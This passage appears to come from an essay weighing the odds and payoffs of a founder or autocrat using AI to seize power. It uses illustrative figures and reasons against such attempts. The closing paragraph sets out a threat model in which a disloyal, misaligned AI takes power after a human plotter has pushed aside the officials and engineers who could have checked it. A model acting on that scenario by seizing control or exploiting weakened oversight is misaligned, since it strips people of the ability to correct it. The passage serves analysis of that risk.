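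People also adopt new technology slowly. American cities had power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not drive most of the country's factory machinery until about 1920. But a would-be controller of AI would not need such widespread adoption. An AI company can use its own systems immediately, and an autocrat can order the police to use AI. Slow adoption is therefore a better safeguard against world conquest, which requires factories and armies, than against a seizure of power in one country.

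### The founder's own odds

Heads of government account for most of the 23 per cent chance that a few people will control the future. If five founders shared the remaining 8 per cent equally, and the invented figures for superintelligence and alignment were right, each would have less than a 1 per cent chance. But a founder who reads the 23 per cent figure may think that he himself has nearly a one in four chance.

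He could fairly object that the 8 per cent includes futures in which no founder tries, so one who did try would have better odds. But the odds would need to be much better to justify an attempt. In the earlier illustration, an ambitious founder valued her own order at 100 and pluralism at 80, and seeking control reduced the value of either outcome by 10. If she had no rival and a failed attempt left pluralism intact, she should try only if her chance of winning was above 50 per cent. If a failed attempt left a world that she valued at 40, she would need a chance above 83 per cent.

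Evidence that nobody is likely to succeed should reassure a preventive founder too, but it has to be much stronger than the evidence that would stop an ambitious one. In the same illustration, the preventive founder would compete with a known rival unless a lone seeker's chance of success fell below one in eight.

Hanson warned that a project could cause a serious conflict by announcing a takeover it could not carry out. An attempt could also fail by handing power to the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who attempted one would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI proved disloyal, the plotter would already have pushed aside the soldiers, officials and engineers who might have stopped it.
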